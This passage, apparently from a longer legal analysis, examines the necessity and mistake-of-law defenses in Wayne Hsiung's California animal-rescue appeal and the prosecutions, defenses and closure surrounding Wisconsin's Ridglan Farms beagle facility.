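The judges held that the same preparation showed there had been no emergency but was also evidence of an honest belief, which is why they overturned two of the convictions. These findings are consistent because necessity depends on both the defendant's beliefs and the situation. Hsiung could have sincerely believed that he was facing an emergency, and even had a law professor's analysis to support him, when there was no emergency in the legal sense.

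But planning by itself is weak evidence against an emergency. If engineers told a village that its dam would fail in ten days, and the owner was abroad and the authorities refused to act, a resident might spend a week arranging to dig a drainage channel across the owner's land. That preparation would not make the flood less dangerous, and it would be foolish to insist that the resident wait until the water reached the houses. A court that considered only the week of planning would overlook the danger that prompted it.

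The resident's actions during that week would matter more. The week would count heavily against a necessity defense if a judge could have ordered the owner to drain the dam and the resident never asked, but much less if the resident had asked and been refused. The second condition in *Lovercamp* reflects this distinction by accepting a history of futile complaints in place of having no time to complain. The appeal judges could have asked whether Hsiung had any useful lawful step left to take, and they could have drawn a strong answer from section 599a. Instead, they relied mainly on his planning.

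The timing of the actions is better evidence against Hsiung than the amount of preparation. Aviram, the law professor whose opinion he carried, gave it to him on May 17, 2018, and he waited another twelve days. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the birds' condition determined the date, which was the last day of the conference. The resident in the dam example would have dug as soon as possible. Hsiung seems to have chosen a day when several hundred supporters were in the area, which made sense for a demonstration but could not help any hen that died before then.

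The size of the action also counted against him. A few people could have removed the chickens the activists took, so it is hard to argue that the birds' condition required hundreds of people and a live stream. At Reichardt, the neck locks could have killed someone, and they did not help any ducks reach a veterinarian. Even if the judges had found an emergency, they could have asked whether parts of the actions were necessary to deal with it, and whether those parts created a greater danger than the one the activists were trying to prevent.

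A rescue planned around a particular animal would make a better test. Suppose an investigator finds a hen with an untreated prolapse on Monday, swears a complaint before a magistrate the same afternoon, and calls the sheriff. By Tuesday night nobody has come, so she goes back with a veterinarian and takes only that hen. She has planned the entry, and she may have expected to find sick birds. But she has evidence of an urgent need, has tried the route the judges identified, and did not delay for publicity. It is unclear from the ruling whether a California jury could consider her defense. Simpson advises farm owners that the emergency requirement "significantly narrows" the defense for activists who plan in advance, and most trial judges would probably read it that way.

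Hsiung asked the California Supreme Court to review the case. The attorney general, unhappy with the part of the ruling that favored Hsiung, asked the court to depublish the opinion, which would have stopped lawyers from citing it as precedent. The court denied both requests, according to its *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026). The opinion now binds trial judges throughout California unless another appeal court disagrees with it, although the denial of review does not mean that the justices agreed with the decision. Trial judges can no longer exclude animals from the defense altogether, but they can cite the opinion to keep the defense from a jury whenever activists have planned a rescue well in advance.

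## The California appeal: why honest reliance on legal advice mattered

Hsiung lost on necessity, but he also argued that he had honestly believed the defense applied because two lawyers had told him so. Three of the four charges required specific intent, which a mistake of law can negate, and the appeal judges agreed that the jury should have heard about his belief.

### What the lawyers wrote and what the jury heard

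Aviram's opinion on Sunrise Farms analyzed each element of necessity, including the emergency requirement, according to the ruling reproduced in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026). Her opinion and Klapper's advice about Reichardt Duck Farm also touched on section 597e, which covers feeding neglected impounded animals.

Judge Passaglia let the jury consider whether Hsiung had made an honest mistake about section 597e, but not about necessity. She reasoned that necessity does not disprove any part of a crime, so a mistaken belief in it could not disprove intent. She excluded all evidence about necessity and ordered every reference to it redacted from the two legal opinions, although she acknowledged that the "vast majority" of both concerned necessity.

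This left the jury with a version of Hsiung's beliefs that was easy to attack. According to Vellucci's trial coverage in the Davis Vanguard, Aviram testified that section 597e would protect someone who trespassed to bring food and water to the animals in the footage. But a Sunrise owner testified that he never saw activists feed or water the birds, and the prosecutor pointed out to Aviram that the section would not apply to a large group that had come to film. Jurors could reasonably have concluded that Hsiung's reliance on section 597e was a pretext. They did not know that the opinion he carried into the farm mostly concerned a different defense, which would have explained why he was taking birds away.

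### What the jurors asked

During deliberations, the jurors repeatedly asked Passaglia about mistake of law. They first asked whether it applied to the law Hsiung had broken or to the law he believed made his act lawful, and she referred them back to her instructions. A few days later, they asked whether they could consider section 597e as the mistake, and she said yes. Later that day, they asked whether "the law" in the instruction meant the trespass statute or "the law considered generally." She answered that they could consider a mistake about section 597e.

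The jurors' question about the law in general is the best evidence that the excluded opinions mattered. They asked whether a mistake about some other law could count, and Hsiung had two legal opinions about that kind of mistake.

In their last question, shortly before the verdict, the jurors asked whether they could convict Hsiung of conspiracy if he was the only one not acting under a mistake of law. Passaglia said no, because at least one other conspirator also needed the required intent. The question suggests that some jurors had decided that Hsiung, a trained lawyer, was not mistaken about section 597e, but that his fellow activists might have been. This makes it hard to argue that reading the full opinions could not have changed the result, though it doesn't prove that the jury would have acquitted him.

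### Why a wrong belief can defeat a charge

The appeal judges relied on two earlier cases to explain when a mistake about the law shows that a defendant lacked the required intent.

The three defendants in *People v. Marsh*, a 1962 California Supreme Court case, had taken money from sick people for electric machines they claimed could cure almost any ailment. One machine cost $175 and had the same design as a $49.95 device that television repairmen used. Prosecutors charged the defendants with attempted theft, conspiracy to commit theft, and conspiracy to practice medicine without a license. The defendants said they had relied on reports from doctors and scientists. The trial judge let them testify that they had received the reports but excluded the contents as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true.

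The Supreme Court overturned the theft-related convictions of the two defendants who appealed. They had offered the reports only to show why they believed the machines worked, not to prove that they did. The same reasoning applies to Aviram's opinion. Hsiung needed the jury to know what she had told him, whether or not it was correct.

The license charge raised the question of mistaken beliefs about the law. Practicing medicine without a license does not require specific intent, and the trial judge had told the jury that the conspiracy charge didn't either. The justices held that this instruction was wrong because people who agree to do something illegal are not guilty of conspiracy unless they intend to break the law. But the justices upheld the conviction because the defendants' own testimony showed they knew they needed a license and did not have one.

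*P. v. Urziceanu*, a 2005 appeal decision on Justia, describes a case closer to Hsiung's. The defendant ran a medical marijuana cooperative called FloraCare and wrongly believed that a state law allowing patients and their caregivers to grow marijuana also covered the cooperative. He had talked to lawyers and public officials to make sure he was acting legally, but the trial judge excluded evidence that he had consulted lawyers. The appeal court called that judge "half right and half wrong." The defendant's mistake would have been no defense to selling marijuana, but it was a defense to conspiring to sell it, so the court overturned the conspiracy conviction.

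The defendant in the marijuana case must have known that selling marijuana was generally a crime, but he mistakenly thought that an exception applied to him. This answers the prosecutors' argument that Hsiung's two defenses were incompatible because nobody can believe both that an act is lawful and that they have no choice but to break the law. The judges called this logic flawed. A driver who takes a dying passenger through a red light knows that running red lights is illegal and may also believe that the law makes an exception for the emergency. Hsiung could similarly have known that trespassing was a crime and believed that necessity justified it.

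### Why one conviction stood

| Count | Charge | Intent required | Jury | Outcome on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to refuse to leave private property (felony) | Specific | Guilty | Reversed |
| 2 | Refusing to leave private property (misdemeanor) | General | Guilty | Upheld |
| 3 | Conspiracy to enter with intent to interfere with a business (felony) | Specific | No verdict | Not before the court |
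| 4 | Entering with intent to interfere with a business (misdemeanor) | Specific | Guilty | Reversed |

Counts 1 and 2 concerned the same kind of trespass. Count 2 required only general intent, so Hsiung's belief that he was allowed to stay did not matter. To convict him of conspiracy on count 1, prosecutors also had to prove that he had intended to break the law. Under *Marsh*, a jury could therefore find him guilty of refusing to leave but not guilty of planning with others to do so. This is because conspiracy punishes the agreement itself, and people who think their plan is legal have not agreed to commit a crime.

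Hsiung also attacked count 2 on free speech grounds. He argued that the statute favored one kind of protest over another because it exempts lawful union activity. The judges rejected this argument because the statute separately exempts any activity that the state or federal constitution protects.

The reasoning on count 4 is weaker than on count 1. Under *Marsh* and *Urziceanu*, conspirators must intend to break the law, but the statute behind count 4 requires an intent to interfere with a lawful business. Someone could intend to stop a farm's work for a day while honestly believing that the law allowed it. The judges treated both counts as requiring an intent to violate the law and did not explain why count 4 did. Passaglia had taken a similar view when she let the jury consider section 597e on that count.

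The judges could have upheld the convictions only if they were sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the error had made no difference. Prosecutors argued that Hsiung was not entitled to the instruction, but they did not argue that its absence was harmless. The judges wrote that the jury had heard "a much more limited version of the story."

### The attorney general's objection

The attorney general's office thought the ruling confused necessity with mistake of law. In a request to the California Supreme Court quoted by Roemer, Seth Schalit, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the ruling "makes a defendant's own moral code a defense to specific intent crimes." He argued that a defendant who knows an act is illegal but honestly believes the greater good justifies it could now claim to have lacked the required intent, so that "a belief in necessity is now a defense."

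This goes further than the judges' holding. Suppose one activist says, "A court will convict me, but saving these hens is right," and another says, "A law professor told me this is legal." Only the second is mistaken about the law. The first understands the law and disagrees with it, which is no defense under *Marsh* or *Urziceanu*. The California Farm Bureau's *The People V. Wayne Hsiung* (2026), a summary for farmers, describes the holding more accurately: the jury should have been able to consider whether Hsiung believed his conduct was lawful.

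But Schalit had a reason to worry, because the defendant in *Urziceanu* could read the marijuana law, whereas necessity requires people to judge which of two harms is worse. Someone who thinks a hen's suffering matters more than a farmer's right to exclude strangers will easily believe that it also matters more under the law. People can more easily make honest mistakes about a vague defense, and prosecutors have more trouble proving that those mistakes were not honest.

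A judge can still refuse the instruction if the defendant knew facts that made the belief "wholly unreasonable." The *Urziceanu* court added that the instruction is unnecessary where nobody could reasonably think the plan was legal, as in a conspiracy to commit murder. Even when the judge gives the instruction, jurors may not believe the defendant.

### Whether the belief was honest

The judges held only that Hsiung should have been able to ask a jury to decide whether he had held his belief in good faith. They did not decide that question themselves, because neither side had addressed it. They also left a trial judge free to limit or exclude the experts' opinions on other grounds.

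Hsiung had some good evidence that he honestly relied on legal advice. Aviram had analyzed the defense in detail, and he showed her opinion to one of the owners during the action, which is what someone who believed in it would do. But he was a lawyer and could judge how uncertain her conclusion was. Her opinion was about a person removing sick animals, so it is less clear that he could rely on it for an event with several hundred people, some of whom locked themselves to machinery.

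Simpson advises farm owners to look closely at where the advice came from, because he thinks a "result-oriented legal opinion by an animal rights lawyer" will probably undermine a claim of good faith. He is right that an opinion is weak evidence of good faith if the activists had already decided to act and wanted a document to show the police. But a lawyer's sympathy for animals does not make the advice dishonest, and companies also ask lawyers they trust whether a plan is legal. A jury would learn more from what the activists told the lawyer, whether the lawyer discussed the weak points, and whether the activists would have called off the rescue if the lawyer had said it was illegal.

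A prosecutor can also argue that activists who want to be prosecuted to establish a right to rescue, as DxE hopes to do, know they don't have that right yet. The activists could reply that they thought the right already existed and wanted a court to confirm it. That belief was easier to hold in 2018, when no California appeal court had decided whether necessity could cover a planned rescue.

### The end of the case

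The ruling allowed prosecutors to retry Hsiung on counts 1 and 4. The appeal judges denied a rehearing on May 12, and the California Supreme Court left the opinion in place on July 29, so it remains a precedent on both mistake of law and necessity.

On August 28, the defense announced that the state had dropped the charges behind the reversed convictions (Animal Activist Legal Defense Project, *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal*, 2026). Prosecutors had little to gain from a retrial because Hsiung had already served his jail time, the events were seven and eight years old, and a new jury could have heard much more about the legal advice. The dismissal means that no jury will decide whether he honestly relied on that advice.

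His misdemeanor conviction on count 2 stands, but the restitution he owes the farms is less certain. In November 2025, Passaglia ordered him to pay $87,195 to Sunrise Farms and $104,509 to Weber Family Farms. *DxE Co-founder Ordered to Pay $191,704 In Restitution* (2025), from the Sonoma County District Attorney's Office, tied the order to his felony conspiracy conviction as well as to trespass. The appeal judges later reversed the felony conviction, but their opinion does not mention restitution.

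### What future defendants can use

A California defendant charged with a specific intent crime can now ask to show the jury a lawyer's advice about necessity, even if the judge has ruled that necessity does not apply. This could also let in evidence about the animals. A veterinarian's report or a film of sick hens may have helped convince the defendant that a rescue was lawful, and under *Marsh* the jury can see such material as evidence of what the defendant believed. Jurors would then learn about the animals' condition, even if the judge tells them to use the material only as evidence of that belief.

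Prosecutors can avoid much of this by charging only general intent crimes. Simpson notes that refusing to leave carries up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. But the charge requires that the owner, the owner's agent, or a police officer told the person to go, so it fits a crowd arguing with a farmer in daylight much better than two people who take a hen at night and leave before anyone sees them. To convict those two, prosecutors would have to find another general intent charge or prove specific intent.

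The ruling also makes it harder for future defendants to claim the same honest mistake. Aviram and Klapper gave their advice before any California appeal court had ruled on a planned rescue. A lawyer who gives that advice today has to add that the judges rejected necessity in Hsiung's case because he had planned so far ahead. An activist who hears this and then spends months preparing a similar action will struggle to persuade a jury that they were honestly mistaken. The honest-mistake defense is more useful to people who acted before April 30, 2026, and to those whose lawyers can point to a real difference from Hsiung's case, such as a particular animal in immediate danger and a sworn complaint that the authorities ignored.

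## The Ridglan Farms beagles in Wisconsin

Ridglan Farms bred beagles for laboratories in Blue Mounds, Wisconsin, about 25 miles southwest of Madison. Activists took three dogs from it in 2017 and 22 in March 2026. In April 2026, about 1,000 people came to take as many of the remaining dogs as they could, and police drove them back with tear gas. By mid-August, every dog had left and the farm was closing for good. No jury has heard a case about any of these removals. Four activists face a burglary trial in January 2027, and the judge has barred them from arguing that the rescue was justified.

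Their case is unusual because another judge in the same county had already found probable cause to believe the owner was breaking the cruelty laws. In Utah and California, activists had alleged crimes that the authorities declined to pursue.

### Three dogs and a canceled trial

Ridglan had been in business since 1966. According to The Progressive, it was the country's second-largest beagle breeder and kept about 2,000 dogs in small cages, sometimes stacked two high, inside windowless buildings. It sold most of the dogs to other laboratories and used some in its own research.

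*Defendant's Motion in Limine Related to Affirmative Defenses* (Carraway, 2024) gives the defense's account of the first removal. On the night of April 17, 2017, Hsiung and Picklesimer entered through an unlocked door. An investigator with long experience of laboratories had told them about the farm, and six months earlier a state inspector had cited it for wire floors that puppies' legs fell through. They saw many dogs in distress and took the three they thought most needed care. A veterinarian later found that all three had inflamed skin between their toes. The youngest, Julie, had been spinning in her cage and turned out to be blind.

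DxE published its findings in May 2018. Three years later, prosecutors charged Hsiung, Picklesimer and a third activist, Eva Hamer, with felonies that carried up to 16 years in prison each. In March 2024, the two sides were still arguing about which defenses the jury could hear. Hsiung had added a religious defense, arguing in *Defendant’s Motion in Limine for a Religious Justification* (2024) that his Buddhist beliefs obliged him to help animals in extreme suffering.

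The Progressive reports that the charges were dismissed ten days before the trial, at Ridglan's request and over Hsiung's objection. Hsiung wrote in Simple Heart's *Why We Have the Right to Rescue the Ridglan Dogs* that the dismissal came on the first day of trial. The earlier date is more likely, since *The Case That Didn't Happen*, an Animal Law Podcast interview with two of the defense lawyers, also places the dismissal before the trial.

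Ridglan said it had received threats from animal rights activists. That may well be true, but the company had another reason to avoid a trial. Hsiung wanted to use it to publicize conditions at the farm, and the defense planned to show the jury inspection reports and call a veterinarian to testify. The dismissal spared Ridglan the presentation of that evidence at trial and left every question about the defenses undecided.

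### The special prosecutor

The activists then asked the Dane County district attorney, Ismael Ozanne, to bring cruelty charges against Ridglan. When he did not, Dane4Dogs, a local group, filed a petition in court with Hsiung and another animal organization. A Wisconsin statute allows a judge to permit a criminal complaint when a district attorney refuses to issue one, as Dane4Dogs' *Post-Hearing Brief* explains.

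Judge Rhonda Lanford heard the evidence on October 23, 2024. A former employee, Scott Gilbertson, described holding dogs tightly while staff who were not veterinarians cut away prolapsed eye glands with scissors. The dogs received no anesthesia and no pain relief afterwards. Other testimony concerned waste, poor ventilation and operations on dogs' vocal cords to quiet their barking.

In January 2025, Lanford found probable cause to believe that Ridglan had committed multiple crimes of cruelty and appointed a special prosecutor. In *Judge Orders Special Prosecutor to Investigate Dog Breeder*, the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project, a University of Denver law program that has represented Hsiung, called this a rare opportunity for accountability.

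The special prosecutor was Tim Gruenke, the district attorney of La Crosse County. In October 2025, after an eight-month investigation, he agreed not to charge Ridglan, and the company agreed to give up its state breeding license by July 1, 2026. Ridglan could keep about 150 dogs for its own research, and the agreement did not stop it from selling the others to laboratories before the deadline.

Ridglan has always denied mistreating dogs, and said on its website that nobody had ever presented credible evidence of cruelty. No court convicted it, and probable cause is a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But sworn testimony from people who had worked there is credible evidence by most standards, and Gruenke himself concluded that the eye procedures violated state veterinary rules.

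The petition resembles the sworn complaint that California's appeal judges faulted Hsiung for never trying. In Wisconsin he did use the lawful route, and it accomplished more than any complaint in the earlier cases. But the agreement did not come until about 19 months after the activists renewed their request to Ozanne, and the dogs stayed where they were.

Before the break-in, the Nonhuman Rights Project and the Denver lawyers filed one more lawsuit, asking for a writ of habeas corpus, the order a court uses to test whether someone's detention is lawful. Law Week Colorado's *Animal rights attorneys denounce dismissal of Ridglan Farms case* reports their complaint that the October agreement gave the dogs no extra protection in the meantime. Ridglan's lawyers replied in *Respondent's Motion to Dismiss Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2026) that habeas corpus applies only to people and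 that dogs are personal property in Wisconsin.

Judge Stephen Ehlke dismissed the suit on February 6, the day after Ridglan filed that motion, according to Nonhuman Rights Project's *Animal Rights Attorneys Denounce Dismissal of Case Seeking to Protect Ridglan Dogs* (2026). In May, Schrank, Berry and Carraway asked a higher court to reverse his decision (*Petitioner-Appellants' Opening Brief*, 2026). By then, activists had broken into the farm.

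### The March break-in

On March 15, 2026, dozens of people got out of vans near the farm, some in white laboratory suits and others in black. According to the criminal complaint, as described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dozens charged with trying to steal thousands of beagles from research facility* (2026), some of them cut through the fence and broke at least one window with hammers, crowbars and other tools. A few had radios with earpieces, and others streamed the event on Facebook. Organizers had spent weeks recruiting participants, scouting the site, holding a training session and buying protective gear, saws and mallets.

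The deadline was part of their motive. Holmes (2026) reported in *A chapter closes as the remaining Ridglan beagles are freed* that activists feared Ridglan would kill the dogs it could not sell before it lost its license. This was a more specific danger than the general conditions on the farm. But the license did not expire for another three and a half months, and the activists' fear that the company might kill the dogs was weaker evidence than a company plan to do so would have been.

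Reports disagree about how many dogs the activists took. The criminal complaint and The Progressive give 22, while *Animal rescue group says it bought nearly 1,500 research beagles* (Bauer, 2026) gives 30. Activists may have carried 30 dogs out of the buildings and police may have recovered eight, since officers made many arrests at the scene, but none of these reports confirms this. Twenty-two is the better figure for the number that got away, because prosecutors have alleged it and will have to support it in court.

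### The April attempt

The second action was much larger. Organizers came on April 18, a day before the date they had announced, hoping for some surprise, but Ridglan was prepared. It had put up new barriers and filled a trench with manure, for which it later received a citation. Private guards and officers from at least 17 agencies were waiting, and they used tear gas, pepper spray, rubber bullets and two grenades that scatter rubber fragments and a chemical irritant. The activists did not remove any dogs. Police arrested 29 people, including Hsiung, who spent three days in jail.

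The two sides describe that day very differently. One activist, Daniel Zellman, said he was standing with people who were not trying to get in when someone came up and sprayed him in the eye. Rebekah Robinson, the president of Dane4Dogs, said that an officer tackled her as she ran from him and that she spent six hours with her hands tied. Another activist lost teeth. Five days later, activists filed a federal lawsuit over the use of force.

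Ridglan called the crowd a "violent mob" and blamed the injuries on Hsiung, saying he had turned to vigilantism because he disliked the outcome of the legal process. That account omits that Hsiung was one of the petitioners who got a special prosecutor appointed. Still, the process had left the dogs with Ridglan, and Hsiung then helped organize an attempt to take them.

Ridglan Farms had also objected to lawful campaigning. It sued Dane4Dogs over a campaign that included protests and taking part in official complaint procedures, but a judge dismissed the suit, according to In Business Madison's *Court dismisses Ridglan Farms lawsuit*.

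The sheriff, Kalvin Barrett, said that his officers were trying to protect property and uphold the law. He did not simply take the company's side on the dogs, as his office asked in April to join state officials on an unannounced inspection of the farm. The request was denied. He also said that police could not close a business because they disagreed with what it did. This is a reasonable account of a sheriff's powers, especially since a prosecutor had just settled the cruelty case. But it does not address the separate complaint that officers used too much force, which will have to be resolved in the federal lawsuit.

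### The sales and the charges

Eleven days after the failed attempt, two welfare groups, Big Dog Ranch Rescue and the Center for a Humane Economy, announced they had agreed to buy about 1,500 dogs for an undisclosed price. On June 15, Big Dog Ranch Rescue announced a second agreement for the last 475 dogs. Under it, Ridglan would permanently end its research and testing as well as its breeding and sales, according to the Associated Press' *Beagle breeding farm to shutter for good* (2026).

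The last dogs left on August 12. Polcyn (2026) reported in *Ridglan Farms beagles* that more than 2,100 had left since May 1. This is somewhat more than the combined total in the two agreements, probably because other rescue groups also bought dogs from the farm.

In April, prosecutors charged Hsiung, Aditya Aswani, Misha Lunsky and Dean Wyrzykowski over the March break-in. They charged 47 more people on July 3, according to *Prosecutors charge 47 people in March 'open rescue' of Ridglan Farms beagles* (Polcyn and Mandella, 2026). The 47 came from 19 states, Washington, D.C., and Canada. Each faces a burglary charge with a maximum sentence of 12 and a half years, and they first appeared in court on October 19.

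The sheriff's office had also referred the son-in-law of Ridglan's owner to prosecutors. *Dozens charged after 'open rescue' at Ridglan Farms* (Polcyn, 2026) reports that prosecutors had not charged him as of July.

### Three defenses under Wisconsin law

Wisconsin, unlike California, defines the necessity defense by statute, and its version is much narrower. Under section 939.47, the danger must come from the "pressure of natural physical forces," and the defendant must reasonably believe that breaking the law is the only way to prevent an imminent public disaster, or imminent death or great bodily harm to "the actor or another."

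Wisconsin's necessity defense is available to a hiker caught in a storm, but generally not to someone who acts against a danger created by another person. Two neighboring sections of the statutes may offer that person a defense. Lawyers for the 2017 defendants asked for all three defenses.

| Defense | Source of the danger | Who can be protected | How serious the danger must be |
|---|---|---|---|
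| Necessity (939.47) | Natural physical forces | The defendant or "another" | Imminent death, great bodily harm or public disaster |
| Coercion (939.46) | A threat by a person | The defendant or "another" | Imminent death or great bodily harm |
| Defense of others (939.48) | Unlawful interference by a person | A "3rd person" | Any unlawful interference, if the force used is moderate |

Carraway argued that, for the necessity defense, a natural force can have a human origin. A Wisconsin court had listed fires and shipwrecks as examples of natural forces, and people can cause both. He wrote that infections and psychological disorders may likewise begin with an owner's neglect and then develop on their own. Prosecutors dismissed this argument in the State of Wisconsin's *State’s Response to the Defendant Paul Picklesimer’s Motions in Limine* (2024): "A dog owner is not a storm, fire, or wind."

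Carraway's argument is better than that reply suggests, because bacteria in a dog's paw are as natural as a storm. Hsiung concedes that it would not cover the eye operations, which were plainly human acts. Another difficulty is *State v. Anthuber* (1996), in which a man caught injecting heroin in jail pleaded necessity. The court held that his addiction was not a natural physical force because it began with his decision to use drugs. By that reasoning, an infection caused by a wire floor is not a natural force either, because it began with the company's decision to use wire floors. The defense could fairly reply that Anthuber had caused his own emergency and the beagles had not, but no Wisconsin court has adopted that distinction.

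An older decision, *State v. Olsen* (1980), is a bigger problem for the defense. A protester had tried to stop a truck carrying spent nuclear fuel that he thought unsafe. The court refused him the necessity defense because a company's decision to ship fuel is not a natural force. It added that necessity generally does not apply to civil disobedience aimed at changing a political decision. Carraway answered that taking a suffering dog to a veterinarian prevents harm directly, while blocking a road does not. This answers the court's second point but not its first, since breeding dogs in cages is also a company's decision.

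The coercion defense covers danger from people. The prosecutors argued that Ridglan had threatened nobody, including the defendants. But the statute does not require that the person making the threat also demand the crime. In *State v. Coleman* (1996), which both sides cited, a man who had just been robbed picked up a gun when he heard people breaking down his door. A dog in immediate danger from its owner could be a similar case, if a dog counts as "another" under the statute.

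The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2025 that the elements of coercion must be present throughout a continuing crime. A group that spends weeks training for an event would have trouble showing that it acted under an immediate threat from start to finish.

Defense of others is the most promising of the three defenses on the seriousness of the harm. It covers any "unlawful interference" with a third person, and the statute counts anything the criminal law forbids as unlawful. Wisconsin law forbids cruelty to animals, which it defines as causing "unnecessary and excessive pain or suffering." Scientific experiments are exempt, but Carraway argued that breeding is not, and Lanford's later finding of probable cause supports that argument.

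The difficulty is whether a dog counts as a "person." Carraway pointed out that corporations and cities count as persons in Wisconsin, and that a Massachusetts trial court had let a man claim that he was defending a dog. He also relied on a 1985 Wisconsin decision that let officers enter without a warrant to stop animals' suffering. The prosecutors replied that a statute lists corporations and public bodies as persons but not dogs, and that an exception for police gives private citizens no right to break in.

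They also said that if the beagles were persons, the defendants had kidnapped them. This argument is weak, because the same logic would make Ridglan guilty of imprisoning about 2,000 persons. But it shows how much else would change if a trial judge read "person" to include dogs, and a judge could reasonably leave that step to the legislature or a higher court. The privilege is also written for force against someone else, such as pushing away an attacker, and cutting a fence and carrying off a dog is not an obvious example of that.

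The judge's decision about whether any of these defenses applies matters more in Wisconsin than in California. A Wisconsin defendant needs only "some evidence" to get the jury instruction, and the state must then disprove the defense beyond a reasonable doubt. In California, the defendant has to prove necessity.

### Judge Hyland's ruling

In September 2026, the four defendants announced that they would argue the March rescue was legally justified (Animal Activist Legal Defense Project, *Dog Rescuers Lay Out Legal Defense*, 2026). Judge John Hyland refused to allow that argument, as Rickert reported on November 20 in *Animal rights activists can't argue their Ridglan Farms efforts were legal* (2026).

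The decision also affects what jurors will learn about the farm. The defense had wanted to introduce evidence of cruelty to show that the defendants were rescuing dogs, not committing burglary, according to The Madison Focal's *Dane County judge blocks 'rescue defense' in Ridglan Farms break-in trial* (2026). Carraway, who represents Aswani, said the jury would now "get only part of the story."

Hyland had firm statutory grounds for excluding necessity, because Wisconsin requires the danger to come from a natural force. He therefore did not need to decide whether the activists had planned for too long, which was the California judges' reason for ruling against Hsiung. For coercion and defense of others, he did have to decide whether a dog counts as "another" or a "person," and no Wisconsin appellate court had said that it does.

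If he had reached the facts, Ridglan's record would have helped both sides. The defendants could have shown that a judge had found probable cause of cruelty, that the district attorney had declined to prosecute, and that a court had just dismissed their lawsuit. Prosecutors could have answered that the state had by then investigated the farm and set a date for breeding to end. A jury might have had trouble deciding whether waiting until July was a reasonable alternative when a dog was in pain in March.

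Hsiung argues in Simple Heart for a possible defense separate from justification. He says that people who honestly believe an owner has lost the right to an animal do not intend to steal it, which could defeat a charge of burglary or theft. He bases that belief on a chapter of Wisconsin law under which an abused animal can be treated as unclaimed. The chapter also lets private individuals take custody of an abandoned animal on behalf of a local government and bring it to a pound.

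This reading of the law is strained. Ridglan was guarding the dogs, not abandoning them, and activists who broke in without the county's permission were hardly acting on its behalf. But their belief could still be sincere, and a sincere belief, even a mistaken one, was enough to overturn two of Hsiung's convictions in California. Hsiung acknowledges that his theories are largely untested and that a judge may not let a jury hear this one. It would also be hard to present without some of the evidence about cruelty, because he says the cruelty took away the owner's rights.

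The argument used in Utah, that a sick animal is worthless to its owner, looks less useful here. Rescue groups paid Ridglan for beagles weeks after the March break-in, so it is hard to argue that such dogs had no value, although a particular dog might have been too sick to sell.

Prosecutors have moved to drop some of the charges against the four, but the burglary counts remain. If the jury convicts, the defendants can ask an appeals court to decide whether any of the three defenses can apply to people who act to protect an animal, a stage the 2017 case never reached.

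### What closed the farm

Activists, rescue groups and state officials can each claim some credit for the closure. Their shares are easier to judge separately for the end of breeding, the release of the dogs to homes, and the end of research.

The petition led to the end of breeding at Ridglan. The farm agreed to give up its license in October 2025, five months before the March break-in, so neither of the 2026 actions could have caused this. The 2017 removal may have helped indirectly, because the failed prosecution left Hsiung looking for another way to bring the farm to court. But the petition might have succeeded without it, since the hearing relied heavily on testimony from former employees and veterinarians, and Dane4Dogs had been campaigning against the farm for years.

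The October agreement also explains much of why Ridglan was willing to sell dogs in the spring. After July 1, it could not sell to outside laboratories and could keep only about 150 dogs for itself, which left more than 1,800 to get rid of. As the deadline approached, a rescue group willing to take 1,500 at once was a convenient buyer.

The agreement does not explain why Ridglan chose a rescue group over a laboratory. The raids may have influenced the choice, since they made the farm nationally known and a laboratory that bought Ridglan dogs in May would have risked becoming the next target. Lauree Simmons, the president of Big Dog Ranch Rescue, told the Associated Press that the activists had "put the message out," while her own group wanted to act legally.

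The timing of the sale is weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven days is very little time to negotiate the purchase of 1,500 dogs and find places for them, so the talks may well have started before April 18. Simmons declined to say how long they had taken. If they began before March 15, the raids could have sped up the deal or improved its terms, but could not have prompted the talks.

Pressure also came from Congress. On April 16, Mark Pocan, who represents the area, asked the health secretary why federal money was still going to experiments on Ridglan dogs. On the day the sale became public, a House committee adopted Pocan's amendment aimed at the farm. Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, asked for the funding to stop. Publicity from the March break-in may have made these efforts more urgent.

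The raids probably had their greatest effect on Ridglan's decision to end its research. The company had kept the right to experiment on its own dogs, and in June it gave that up too. Simmons, who had negotiated with the company, told the New York Times that after all the activists' actions, "I think they may have had enough." Ridglan's statement gives this some support, since it asked for an end to what it called a years-long campaign of harassment against its owners, staff and neighbors. Another, simpler explanation is that a research operation with 150 dogs and no income from breeding may not have been worth keeping open, particularly with guards to pay.

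A breeder can close without a mass raid. In 2022, a comparable facility in Virginia had to give up 4,000 beagles for adoption after repeated violations of federal law. The evidence suggests that the petition and the license agreement would have ended Ridglan's breeding on their own, and that the raids made it more likely that the dogs would go to homes and that the laboratory would also close. How much more likely depends on when the purchase talks began.

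The 22 dogs that activists carried out themselves were about 1 percent of those that left Ridglan in 2026. The rescue may have made a large difference to each of them, because nobody could know in March that a sale was coming. The mass action in April removed no dogs, so any good it did came through publicity and pressure on the company.

### Whether a mass attempt is still open rescue

In 2017, three people entered Ridglan Farms at night, took three dogs and later published an account of their actions. In April 2026, about 1,000 people tried to get past police in riot gear. Group size alone does not determine whether both actions count as open rescue, since the Sunrise action also drew a crowd.

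The March break-in fits the usual definition of open rescue, since participants streamed it and made little effort to escape prosecution. They used tools, whereas earlier rescuers had gone through unlocked doors, but people can still break into a locked building openly. The April action can fairly be called an attempted open rescue, because the activists again acted in public and tried to remove animals.

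The crowd at Ridglan had a different function from the one at Sunrise, where most people demonstrated while a few took birds. The organizers at Ridglan in April knew that guards and police would be there, and their plan depended on having too many people to stop. Ridglan's phrase "violent mob" overstates the evidence, because a crowd can press forward without attacking anyone, and the serious injuries described were to activists. But a plan to overwhelm police carries a high risk of injury even if most participants intend to stay peaceful. It also changes what the public sees, because much of the footage from April 18 would have shown tear gas instead of someone caring for a dog.

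The choice of animals changed too. Carraway's argument in 2024 depended on the defendants having taken only three dogs with visible symptoms, without trying to take every dog. This made the removal look like emergency care rather than a protest against animal research. People who set out to take as many dogs as possible cannot easily make that argument. They have to argue that every dog on the farm was in danger, which makes their case more like that of the protester who tried to stop the nuclear fuel.

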